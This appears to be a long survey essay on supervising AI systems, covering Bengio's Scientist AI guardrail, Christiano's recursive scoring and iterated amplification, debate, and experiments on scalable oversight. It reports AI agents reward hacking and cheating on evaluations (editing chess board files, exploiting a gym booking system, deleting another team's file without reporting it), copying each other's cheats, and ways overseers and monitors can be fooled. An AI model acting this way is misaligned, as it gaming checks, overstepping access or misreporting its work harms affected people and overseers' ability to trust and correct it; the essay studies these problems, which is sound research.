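Since d is enormous, even a small Ψ can make the share tiny. Suppose errors spread evenly over a million directions, of which only 100 matter for the harm. On average, those 100 directions contain 0.01% of the total squared error, and the chance that they contain 1% or more is below 10⁻⁷⁸⁰⁰. But Ψ can fall sharply if harmful errors lie in directions where Predictors can vary freely without lowering their score much. The mistake about lonely people would be such an error if few training questions exposed it.

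Bengio and colleagues argue that the score would expose most deception, because a deceptive Predictor would have to keep its false answers consistent with its other answers. To hide the danger of a gas leak, for example, it would have to misjudge the gas, the ventilation or the number of people in the building, and each of these affects its answers to other questions. Training penalises contradictions between those answers, and it must give questions about harm a guaranteed minimum weight. When the Predictor uses the Explainer, its answer also depends on the stated reasons, so reaching a false conclusion would require false steps in the reasoning.

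This means that a long campaign of deception would substantially lower a Predictor's average score. It is a weaker safeguard against a Predictor that is wrong only about a few rare questions, because those errors hardly affect the average. The restriction to harms that need many or very large errors is therefore important.

As for C, consequence-invariant training has no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. This could happen if training favours Predictors that plan, as Taylor and Dewey expected, and planners are dangerous more often than other Predictors with the same score. C would then be large even though nobody had rewarded harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether the information available to training can identify dangerous Predictors among those with similar scores.

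The same bound applies even if the errors come from a hidden planner with its own goal inside the Predictor, because the harmful answers still have to depart from the posterior in a coordinated way. But the bound then depends on how rare such planners are, which is what worried Soares and Taylor.

### If training stops short of the ideal

No real Predictor will match the posterior exactly, because the calculation is far too large. The theorem allows for this by covering every stage of training. Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the assumption about C. As the Predictor approaches the posterior, the risk from its guarded answers approaches the risk from the posterior's own. This result gives no assurance about a Predictor that is still some distance from the posterior.

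They also want the Predictor to avoid unjustified confidence. At a tolerance of 10%, for example, it fails if it assigns a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior probability is below 90%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training, assuming the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask. Rare failures can still add up over many answers, and an attacker may search for them with hostile questions, which the proof doesn't cover.

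Designers can leave a margin for error. If they want to withhold any answer with more than a 5% chance of causing harm, and the Predictor's estimates are off by at most two percentage points, they can release only answers with an estimate below 3%. They need to know how large the errors are, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work to measure.

Even a predictor that perfectly matches the ideal posterior might not be safe. If the data don't reveal a hazard, the posterior won't reflect it either. Small risks can also accumulate. If 1,000 answers each add 0.005 to the log-odds of a disaster, and these additions sum, the probability of disaster rises from 0.1% to about 13%, though no single answer comes near a reasonable risk threshold. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate check that the ideal posterior would be safe over the whole deployment.

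Christiano feared that if a predictor's posterior assigned a significant probability to a hostile agent behind its data, such an agent might be able to manipulate the predictor. Bengio and colleagues are more confident about this case. They argue that an honest posterior of this kind would also predict harm from the agent, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. This reply works if the Predictor reports that prediction. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network might contain knowledge that is never expressed in its output, and say that they have only partly solved the problem of extracting it.

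### An agent built around the Predictor

The theorem covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor, not those of people who use it or of an agent that consults it. Someone could ask the Predictor to rate a thousand ways of disabling a power grid, then carry out the one with the best chance of success. Without a guardrail against this, an honest Predictor would make the attack more effective.

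Lu and Bengio propose using the Predictor to supervise agents. Before an agent installs a software patch, for example, the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Fixed rules then determine whether the agent goes ahead, asks a person or stops. Lu and Bengio also recommend limits on the agent's permissions, independent checks and separate monitoring, so that safety doesn't depend on the Predictor alone.

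One of their cases shows what such a supervisor would have to notice. An Australian man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked an AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the first person on the list. A Predictor could easily forecast that a stranger would lose their place, but the guardrail would block the action only if its designers had counted that as a harm.

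Bengio and colleagues anticipate the objection that a passive predictor can't compete with agents, which run experiments, use tools and adapt. They reply that the scaffold can do all this under explicit rules that people can audit. The Predictor may use search results or a program's output as evidence, as long as nobody trains it to influence the world through these tools. They also argue that it needn't predict less accurately than a language model, because sorting the data adds information and removes none. They haven't tested this, and developers would have to train the Predictor from scratch because it can't start from an existing language model.

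The reply shows that an agent could use the Predictor, but not that the agent would be competitive. Developers now train agents by trial and error on the results of their actions. Training the Predictor that way would break the rule that makes it safe, so the skill at acting has to come from somewhere else. A scaffold written by hand might be much less capable. An ordinary AI agent might be capable enough, but then the Predictor has to catch that agent's bad plans, including any the agent designed to look harmless. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such combinations to future work.

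### What exists in late 2026

The case for Scientist AI is still theoretical. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments and give no measured value for R or C. They specify what the sorting of facts and claims must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

LawZero's *Research* page describes one experiment, on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it read one sentence, either by switching some signals off or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence it had been reading when this happened. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers sometimes switch signals off during training, so a model might use this ability to recognise that it is being trained. That matters for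 any argument that relies on a model behaving the same way in training and in use, but the experiment didn't test the Predictor.

LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that it had about 40 staff in July 2026 and hadn't decided what its final product would be. That month, the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale, according to LawZero (2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' models.

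Researchers could start testing the idea before building the full Predictor. Bengio and colleagues suggest taking an existing language model, training it further on sorted data with the new objective, and comparing its safety and reasoning with those of an ordinary language model. They also suggest training many Predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but R might still be too large even if researchers found none, because a search can easily miss something rare.

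## How could people supervise a learner that knows more than they do?

Scientist AI doesn't train its Predictor on rewards for results, but developers usually train agents that way. Once such a learner knows more than the person scoring it, the scorer, like the party planner's user, may not be able to tell its best answers from its most convincing ones. Christiano proposes letting the scorer question the learner while deciding on a score, and scoring some of those replies too.

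### Episodes and regret

In Arbital's *Problem*, Christiano restates the steering problem for episodic reinforcement learning. The learner aims for a high total reward over a series of episodes, each a self-contained run of a task. In each episode, it acts in an environment it doesn't know and eventually receives a reward.

The contract compares the learner, A, with a fixed policy, X, which is a rule for what to do in any situation. If r₁ is the reward in the first episode, r₂ the reward in the second, and so on, then

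Regret = [r₁(X) + r₂(X) + …] − [r₁(A) + r₂(A) + …]

A is competitive with X if its regret is small for every sequence of episodes. A is human-level if it is competitive with the behaviour of a particular person, such as Hugh.

Suppose the task is answering customers' letters, and Hugh would average 0.8 per letter. The learner averages 0.2 for the first 500 letters and matches Hugh from then on. Its total shortfall, or regret, is 300, however many letters follow. That averages 0.03 per letter after 10,000 letters, and 0.0003 after a million. Regret therefore measures how much training the learner needs to reach Hugh's level. But a regret of 300 would also allow about 167 disastrous letters, each scoring −1 instead of 0.8, at any point.

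A stronger contract requires the learner to compete with any simple modification of itself that a person could describe and carry out, such as "do the same, but check the customer's name before sending". This contract can set a higher standard than Hugh's own performance, but it has to allow more regret for more complicated modifications.

Christiano calls this ability "almost a non-assumption". An algorithm that does well across a range of real environments should also do well in episodes, so people who can build any powerful AI can probably build a good reinforcement learner. He also considers such a learner an especially hard case for most control techniques. His one assumption that looks optimistic is that the learner maximises its reward in each episode separately. He thinks this kind of learner should be easier to build than one that plans across episodes, and most existing algorithms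 already work this way or adapt to it easily.

### Scoring with the learner's help

Arbital's *Steps towards safe AI from online learning* describes the mechanism. To keep it simple, each episode has a single move. The learner receives a question, gives an answer and gets a score between −1 and 1. Every question also carries a level number, N, and

Answer at level N = Predict(N, Q)

Here Q is the question, and Predict is the learner, which gives the answer it expects Hugh to score highly. When Hugh scores an answer at level N, he can ask the learner questions at level N − 1, but at level 0 he judges alone. The system answers every outside question at the top level, M. To turn this into an agent, the builders have it ask "What should the AI do?" and take the action given in the answer.

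Most answers go straight out. With some probability, the system reviews one first:

1. It shows Hugh the question and the answer.
2. Hugh asks the learner questions at the level below, choosing each one in the light of the replies so far.
3. He gives the original answer a score.
4. The system tosses a coin. On heads, it adds the level, question, answer and score to the log from which the learner learns.
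5. It picks one of Hugh's own questions at random and goes back to step 1 with that question and its answer, one level down.

The review ends at level 0, where Hugh has asked nothing that the system could pick. The system withholds its answer until the review ends, unless Hugh tells it to act sooner.

Following a single path keeps the work manageable. If M is 5 and Hugh asks ten questions each time, there are 111,111 answers in total, but a review scores only six. The random choice pushes the learner to answer every question well, as in counterfactual oversight.

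The mechanism closely resembles considered judgment, in which a person writes the answers and the predictor copies them. Here Hugh only has to recognise a good answer, so the learner can give one he would never have thought of. But the learner now looks for whatever scores highly, which is riskier than imitating people. The limit on depth gives some protection because it keeps the questions well-founded. Christiano thought a cleverer design could probably do without the limit, which depends on Hugh's patience.

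### A fault in a pharmacy's program

Imagine that a hospital pharmacy wants to install a 40,000-line program that calculates doses from patients' weights. One clinic records weights in pounds, but the program treats them as kilograms, so that clinic's patients would get more than twice the right dose. Hugh can read a line of code but couldn't check the whole program in a year. In this example, the top level is 2.

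| Level | Who asks | Question | Learner's answer | How Hugh judges it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The pharmacy | Is the program safe to install? | No, it reads one clinic's pounds as kilograms | He asks the level 1 question below |
| 1 | Hugh | This clinic records a patient at 154 pounds. What weight does the program use? | 154 kilograms | He asks the level 0 question below, and similar ones about the other lines involved |
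| 0 | Hugh | What does line 8,214 do to the number 154? | It copies it unchanged | He reads the line himself |

A 154-pound patient weighs 70 kilograms, so once Hugh trusts the level 1 answer, he can see that the pharmacy shouldn't install the program. He trusts it because he has been scoring answers about single lines, where he needs no help. Training should therefore work from the bottom up. The learner first becomes reliable about lines, which makes Hugh's level 1 scores reliable, and those improve his level 2 scores.

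If the learner had instead told the pharmacy that the program was safe, Hugh could have asked it, at level 1, where a fault was most likely to be. A reply that names a real fault gets a high score, so a learner that is good at level 1 will expose its own bad answer at level 2.

But Hugh has to ask the right question. If he had asked only whether each part of the program did its own job, the honest answer would have been yes, because one part copies weights correctly and another multiplies them correctly. The fault lies in how the parts combine. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) includes a question about such combinations in its example of defending a computer network. A person divides the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Dividing these further eventually produces questions such as whether one line in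 a log file looks suspicious.

### How Hugh can judge what he couldn't have produced

Hugh can judge some answers by waiting. If the learner designs a building, he can see whether it meets his needs and whether it falls down, then score the design years later. But the longer he waits, the more likely it is that the top-scoring plan is one that interferes with the scoring, for example by replacing Hugh with a more agreeable rater. Christiano suggests having a second AI help Hugh establish early on that the plan won't affect his ability to judge it. Hugh can then safely wait to see whether the plan works.

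He also wants honest work to earn nearly the maximum score and any manipulation that Hugh detects to earn a very low one. Suppose successful manipulation earns 1 and failed manipulation earns −1. If honest work earns 0.9, manipulation has a higher expected score only when its chance of success is above 95%. If honest work earns 0.2, that threshold drops to 60%.

Pairwise comparison helps keep the honest score high. A score between −1 and 1 is hard to choose because it implicitly compares the answer with an unknown alternative. So Hugh asks the learner what would have been a better answer, compares the two answers, and gives the original a high score if it is better or nearly as good. This suits decisions with no natural scale, such as the route of a new bus line. It works less well if the learner can't think of a better route either.

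Christiano proposes bootstrapping for work that is too complex to check by hand, such as the pharmacy's program. A second AI is rewarded for finding faults in the first one's work, perhaps with access to its reasoning, and Hugh uses a third to check the second. The chain has to end with an AI simple enough for a person to evaluate. The other techniques then only need to let Hugh check each answer with a process slightly simpler than the one that produced it.

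Some evidence suggests that checking gets easier along such a chain. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions, including maths from China's university entrance exam. Some answered directly, others compared two answers and wrote a critique, and others compared two critiques. In a further stage, participants compared two of those comparisons.

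| What people did | Correct, when people wrote the earlier stages | Correct on harder questions, when an AI wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 66% | 44% |
| Compared two answers | 83% | 69% |
| Compared two critiques | 91% | 70% |
| Compared two critiques of critiques | 94% | 66% |

Extra labour doesn't explain the whole gain. A majority vote of five direct answers, which takes about as much work as reaching the third row, was right 82% of the time. With the AI, the gain had almost stopped by the third row and partly reversed in the fourth. The experiment also used questions with definite answers and didn't include critics trained to mislead. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that AI critiques have helped people find flaws in code, though the critics sometimes invent problems.

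When a plan's results would come too late to help Hugh judge it, he can ask for the reasons behind it. Christiano thinks most good plans are good for reasons people can understand. Asking for the most compelling argument would reward persuasion, so he prefers to have a second AI of similar ability look for flaws. Hugh doesn't need to follow the whole argument, because he can keep narrowing the dispute to a smaller question on which the two AIs disagree. Defending a good plan may sometimes be harder than finding it. Christiano replies that Hugh needs these arguments only occasionally, so they can be slow and use a lot of resources. He also thinks using the same AI on both sides should stop either from winning by rhetoric alone.

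Some judgments have no reasons that anyone could argue over. Christiano asks how a machine could convince a society of blind people that a picture shows a horse. It could explain that the training pictures labelled "horse" really were of horses, that the classifier learned to label them reliably, and that the new picture is similar enough to the old ones. Hugh can check each claim without seeing the picture, while another AI looks for weak points. Christiano calls this verifying the process instead of the product. He thinks it could work even for a process with billions of steps, if one AI described each step and another pointed out which descriptions deserved a closer look.

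Yudkowsky gave an example of why good results may not be enough. A program might solve a Rubik's Cube every time but also manipulate the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Tests of its solutions would never reveal the signals, so Hugh would have to know what else the program's author was aiming at. Christiano agreed, and hoped that a more capable overseer with some insight into the author's thinking could find out. He admitted that, in the worst case, checking the process means solving the control problem again for every decision.

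Developers already train models by scoring the steps of their reasoning. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence that this helps comes mainly from maths and programming, where people can label a step right or wrong. Open-ended work by agents often has no such labels.

### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the recursive idea into a training method called iterated amplification. A person, H, answers questions with help from several copies of an agent, X. Amplifyᴴ(X) denotes the whole team. X then learns to give the team's answers in one step instead of many.

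At first X's answers are random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only easy questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then divide slightly harder questions into easy ones for X to answer, and X learns to copy H's answers to the harder questions. As this repeats, H with X's help stays slightly more capable than X alone, so X always has better answers to learn from. Unlike the learner in the scoring mechanism, X copies answers and doesn't search for a high score, although Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to use rewards.

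They tested the method on five artificial problems. In one, the agent sees a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and has to say where a particular item will be after many shuffles. To find its position after 40 shuffles, H asks where it will be after 20, then asks where an item starting from there will be after another 20. X sees correct answers to long questions only when the team works them out.

The agent learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained directly on the right answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Amplification required only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H, compared with the tens of millions of examples used in direct training. It needed so few because a second model learned to imitate how H divides questions, which is much simpler than answering them.

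However, H was a short, hand-written program, not a person, and it always divided the questions correctly. The experiment therefore shows that the training can be stable and efficient without an outside measure of success, but not that people can divide up real work. Christiano and colleagues argue that they can, using the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transport system. A person might ask copies of X about the likely costs, which passengers each design would serve badly, and how often trains would be late. The person then weighs up the replies, and X gradually learns those value judgments too. The division needn't be efficient, because X can learn from ten copies if they do even slightly better than one.

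*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) applied the method to a realistic task. It divided each book in a fixed way, trained the model on the smallest pieces first, and then built summaries from other summaries. But a book is easier to divide than a transport system because it already has chapters and pages.

A recent experiment suggests that people may correct fewer of an AI's mistakes when they work from its answers to smaller questions. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people judge things like whether an agent's plan was unsafe. In one version, an AI divided each problem into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Groups of three people were right 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. But on questions that the AI got wrong by itself, where an overseer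 is most needed, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

The AI chose the questions, so this wasn't quite amplification. On one set of problems it had also filled in 96% of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing its work. Shi and colleagues don't claim that the help caused the drop. But Hugh depends on the learner's replies in much the same way, and a mistaken reply could easily lead him to approve a mistaken answer.

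### From amplification to a benign learner

In 2017, Christiano had already fitted amplification into a larger plan for "benign" model-free reinforcement learning. A model-free learner finds out from rewards what to do, without using a model of the world to plan ahead. By benign he means, roughly, that it doesn't acquire aims that conflict with those of the people it serves. The plan has three ingredients:

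- **Reward learning** turns an overseer's judgments into a reward that can train a new agent.
- **Robustness** keeps that agent benign in situations unlike its training, even if it becomes incompetent there.
- **Deliberation**, or amplification, combines a person with many copies of the agent to make a slower but more capable overseer. For example, the person might think for an hour and consult the agent thousands of times.

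The first two ingredients turn a slow, benign overseer into a fast, benign agent that is somewhat less capable. Amplification then more than restores the lost capability, and the cycle repeats. If every step preserves benignness, the last agent is as benign as the person who started the process.

Small failures could undermine this argument. If the chance that an agent isn't benign starts at one in a million and triples with each cycle, it reaches about 6% after ten cycles. Christiano recognised that the chance of error might grow exponentially, and said that amplification would then have to meet a stricter standard.

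He also wanted the plan to be cheap enough to compete with less careful methods. Suppose the first two ingredients add 10% to the cost of training, and the overseer costs 1,000 times as much to run as the agent but runs only once for every 10,000 runs of the agent. The overseer then adds another 10%, for a total of 20%, which he would have been happy with.

Training a separate agent in every cycle could require far more resources, so he considered using a single agent that learns from rewards it helps to define, as in the recursive scoring mechanism. But the agent might manipulate the rewards in a way that encourages more manipulation. To prevent this, the overseer could sometimes work without the agent or consult an older version of it. The numbered levels have a similar effect because they always lead back to a person working alone.

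Christiano thought there was a very good chance, perhaps as high as 50%, that this basic strategy could eventually train benign agents as capable as any other model-free learner. His greatest technical doubt was about robustness, and Yudkowsky criticized the plan on the same grounds.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argues that people who train a system to do X get something that mostly does X, with odd exceptions that he calls "squiggles". For example, someone can alter a picture so slightly that it looks ordinary to a person, but an image classifier will give it an absurd label. He doesn't expect more computing power to remove such exceptions. A system that combines many trained parts and searches hard for good results will produce unusual situations, where the exceptions are most likely to matter. If a flawed agent helps to train its successor, the successor learns from flawed judgments.

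In the pharmacy, suppose the learner describes every line correctly except those with one rare command, which it always calls harmless. If the command appears in one line in 100,000, the mistake hardly affects its scores. But once the same learner starts writing programs and looking for ones that pass Hugh's checks, it may use that command in all of them.

Yudkowsky also doubts that combining parts can achieve what nobody knows how to build directly. People had to understand flight to build aeroplanes; they didn't do it by working out how to make birds and then joining lots of them together. He doesn't think good parts are enough to make a good whole, either. If thousands of people each carry out one small step of a calculation that none of them understands, their good intentions don't affect what the calculation is for.

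Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts can add up to a system with bad aims, and that any safe method of amplification could probably also produce a safe, though very expensive, AI without it. He called that a great reason to think amplification will be hard. But he thinks bad aims come from particular pressures in a system, so builders can try to add capability without adding those pressures.

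He replied that training can cover the exceptions too, because the system keeps learning from the strange situations it actually produces. When the learner starts to use the rare command, lines containing it come up for review, and Hugh reads one and gives it a low score, which corrects the mistake. The toy experiments give this reply a little support. Answers to longer questions were slightly less accurate because they relied on several shorter ones, but the agent still learned the tasks. However, those were ordinary errors, and nothing in the experiments was searching for ways to exploit them.

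Continued training also comes too late if a single mistake can't be undone, for example if an agent disables the process that would have corrected it. For these cases Christiano hopes for an agent whose behaviour stays very far from anything catastrophic, even if it follows people's intentions imperfectly. This works only if caution doesn't make the agent much harder to train, and if people can tell a cautious agent from one that would fail in some rare situation.

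The amplified team would have to check the new agent by repeatedly searching for a situation in which it would behave badly. The team needn't be perfect. If it fails at 10% of its searches, 10% of the tests are useless, but the agent doesn't necessarily fail in 10% of situations. In the same discussion, a commenter pointed out that the team could do well on average and still miss the fault in one particular agent every time. Christiano proposed making tests of the current agent about half of the team's work, so that missing its fault every time would ruin the team's average. If the regret bound still allowed 1,000 failures, the team could run the test 1,001 times.

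Another commenter objected that for a large task, such as preventing a nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe isn't a separate and simpler job, because many small decisions could all be wrong in the same direction. That seems a serious problem for an agent with broad responsibilities, but less serious for one that only has to leave its own off switch alone.

Christiano's reply answers the objection for mistakes that people can survive and correct. For other mistakes, it depends entirely on the team's search for bad situations, and he acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to set up that search. He said that simply asking the team to find an input on which the agent would misbehave wouldn't work, and that finding a version that would work was an important research goal.

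## Where does supervision of learners fail, and what have experiments found?

Christiano lists his own objections to this kind of supervision in *Challenges for safe AI from RL*, another of his Arbital essays. The learner might pursue the score instead of what the score is meant to measure. Its abilities might be uneven, serving human values might hold it back, and people might be unable to understand the best plans. None of these looked fatal to him, but he wouldn't have wanted to rely on the proposal. He would have much preferred an argument that the system was secure to an incomplete list of problems that each seemed survivable.

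### Pursuing the score

A learner that Hugh scores, like the party planner with its reward button, has an incentive to find whatever answer scores highest, whether or not the answer is good. It might even break into the computer that records the scores. Christiano thinks the problem exists even when Hugh only reads text.

Researchers call this reward hacking, and they can now observe it easily. In a 2025 experiment, Palisade Research told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they can't beat. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that it hacked the game's software in 88% of its runs, sometimes by editing the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of its 123 runs.

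*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model must find a hidden "flag" while staying within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus.

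Cheating also misleads scorers about what a model can do. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Earlier audits of a similar benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs, so anyone relying on them would have thought the problem trivial.

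Cheating rates vary widely between models. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

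The spread suggests that developers can do a lot about reward hacking, at least the kinds testers know how to look for. AISI's results point the same way. CyberScoop reports that more capable models weren't more likely to cheat, and that researchers attributed the cheating to training methods. But even 0.8% is 80 runs in every 10,000, and that rate leaves out any cheating the testers didn't recognise.

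These experiments confirm that the pressure Christiano described exists, but they don't test his remedy, because nobody scored the answers with help from other AIs.

### Is a trick easier to point out than to carry out?

That help is Christiano's main defence. A much smarter AI might fool Hugh, but it should have far more trouble fooling another AI of similar intelligence. Hugh can use the second AI in advance to find and repair weaknesses in his computers or his judgment. He can also ask it whether an answer is manipulative, even before he reads it.

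As in the bootstrapping chain, each helper has to be safer than the one it checks. It might be less intelligent, have less time to think or be limited to short messages. Hugh could also judge the helper more cautiously.

The approach then depends on what Christiano calls the key assumption, that telling people about a possible exploit is in at least one way easier than using it. One such way is that the helper doesn't have to work out the details. For example, a passer-by can tell a bank that its back door doesn't lock without knowing how to rob it.

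Christiano was optimistic mainly because every error he had met was easier to point out than to exploit. This is fairly weak evidence, because he would probably never have heard of an error that was very hard to point out.

Christiano adds a second defence, "safety valves", which give the learner chances to cheat where cheating does little harm. For example, Hugh could regularly stage an argument in which one side has more time and information but must defend an obviously false claim. If that side wins, Hugh has found a flaw he can fix. The safety valves work only if Christiano is right to assume that the learner cares only about the current episode, because a learner that plans across episodes has a reason to save the trick for later.

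Experiments on debate test the main defence more directly. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a language model argue for different answers to a question about a story. The judge couldn't read the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and a program checked that the quotations were real.

| Judge | Correct without help | Correct after a debate |
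|---|---|---|
| A weaker language model | 48% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 88% |

The debaters in this experiment had an advantage over the judge because they had read the story, and a short quotation can give the judge that kind of missing information. It is less clear that debate helps when the debaters are cleverer than the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat unaided judging on questions about a text hidden from the judge, but gave mixed results on tasks where the judge could see everything.

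Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the gap in ability grows. They treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system, and rated both sides with Elo scores, as in chess. They then used the results to estimate how well a chain of overseers would do, in which each model checks a stronger one that then checks the next. This is close to Christiano's proposal. With a total gap of 400 points, they estimated these success rates:

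| Contest | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about spotting liars | 13.5% |
| Finding a deliberate weakness in code | 10.0% |
| War games | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. The result for code counts especially against the key assumption, because hiding a weakness was usually easier than finding it. Christiano could reply that pointing out the problem needs to be easier in only one respect, and that these games didn't test them all. Even so, a success rate of one in ten is too low to serve as a defence.

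### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a deeper difficulty, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains an error without knowing where the error is. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to say which step is wrong.

Suppose a debater falsely claims that an enormous number is prime, and supports this by dividing all the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and asserting that no range contains an actual divisor. The honest debater knows the claim is false, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its divisors. But to point to a range that contains a divisor, the honest debater would have to factorise the number, which might take longer than the age of the universe. Any single range the judge inspects will probably look fine.

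(With prime numbers, the honest debater could just show the judge the quick test. Most questions have no such test.)

The judge can't accept a debater's bare claim that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say that about every sound argument. So Christiano's helper may be able to warn Hugh that something is wrong but have no evidence to show him.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each smaller claim a probability, not find the false one. The prover then has to choose a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, say whether it is too high or too low, and continue the debate on that claim.

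In the example, the estimator can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no divisor. That is reasonable for any one range, but with a small doubt about each of 1,000 ranges, the overall claim could easily be false. If the prover objects that range 412 deserves 100%, it has to defend that statement, and winning would remove only a thousandth of the doubt. The prover, which made the argument, is now the one that has to know where it is strong or weak.

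Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computing power as its opponent, provided the argument is stable, which roughly means that tiny changes in the probabilities don't change its conclusion. Some true claims may be supported only by long arguments in which every one of a thousand steps must be almost certain, and the method gives no assurance about those claims. It is also unclear how closely trained models would follow the strategies in the proof.

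### Can the helpers pick up bad habits?

When many AIs watch each other, they may also copy each other's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

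Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent more cheating. Most agents copied one that was labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned a cheat down. On new problems with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

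Christiano expected each exploit that people caught to make the system safer, because they could repair the weakness and learn from it. Vaid's results suggest that a caught exploit can also teach other agents to cheat if they can see it. Hugh's helpers have to see suspicious answers to check them. It is unclear whether they would copy the cheats they found, because Vaid's agents were doing tasks, while Christiano would reward the helpers for exposing cheats. It would be sensible to show the helpers no more cheating than necessary.

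### Uneven abilities

An AI might become very good at some things before it can reason well about people. For instance, it might know how to expand its own influence but be unable to explain itself or predict what anyone would approve of.

Christiano wasn't very concerned about this, because people badly want AI that understands them, so that ability will probably develop alongside others. A modest understanding may also be enough. If an AI's only theory of people was that they can magically tell whether something is true by thinking about it, it would still know to give them true explanations.

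The development of AI has supported him on this point, since language models learn from human writing and discuss human wishes fluently. He was less sure whether an AI that behaves well could also *justify* its behaviour. His proposal relies heavily on this, and he thought only evidence would settle it. The evidence here is less encouraging. The models in AISI's tests had the language to describe their cheating honestly, but CyberScoop reports that they often failed to acknowledge it. When a user challenged them, fewer than half said that breaking the rules was wrong.

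The AI that makes plans could also become more capable than the AI that helps people judge them. Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, argued about this with Christiano in December 2022 and asked him to imagine a supervisor that can evaluate plans reaching one day ahead. The planner learns not to propose bad plans of that length. Then it becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a bad long-term plan, which the supervisor and the humans approve because they can't see what is wrong with it.

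Christiano objected that the story leaves out the important step, which is how the planner learned to think years ahead. It might have got better at deduction, or learned to repeat a reasoning step more times than it did in training. However it learned, he saw no reason why the supervisor couldn't improve in the same way. In his simplest version of the scheme, the planner and the supervisor are two parts of one model and see the same data, including the results of everything the planner tries. Developers reward the planner for plans that people rate highly after consulting the supervisor, and the supervisor for answers that people judge to be accurate.

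Alfour thought the planner would learn much of its skill by acting in the world, where it might find methods on the internet, keep notes there and come to depend on outside tools. The planning system would gradually grow beyond the model that developers had trained, and the supervisor's knowledge of that model would matter less. Christiano replied that people would also be judging the decisions that led to this growth. If the planner chose to use a tool in a way that looked risky, the supervisor could help them give that decision a low score. He accepted that a model with even pencil and paper can think in ways that the model alone can't.

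Christiano's argument seems right about knowledge that both the planner and the supervisor can use. It leaves out a case he considered central, in which the planner has computed something that the supervisor doesn't use when answering, even though they share a network. He argued that training will make the supervisor report the planner's knowledge unless some other way of answering scores better. Another way might score better when the plans are inscrutable.

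### Do human values hold an AI back?

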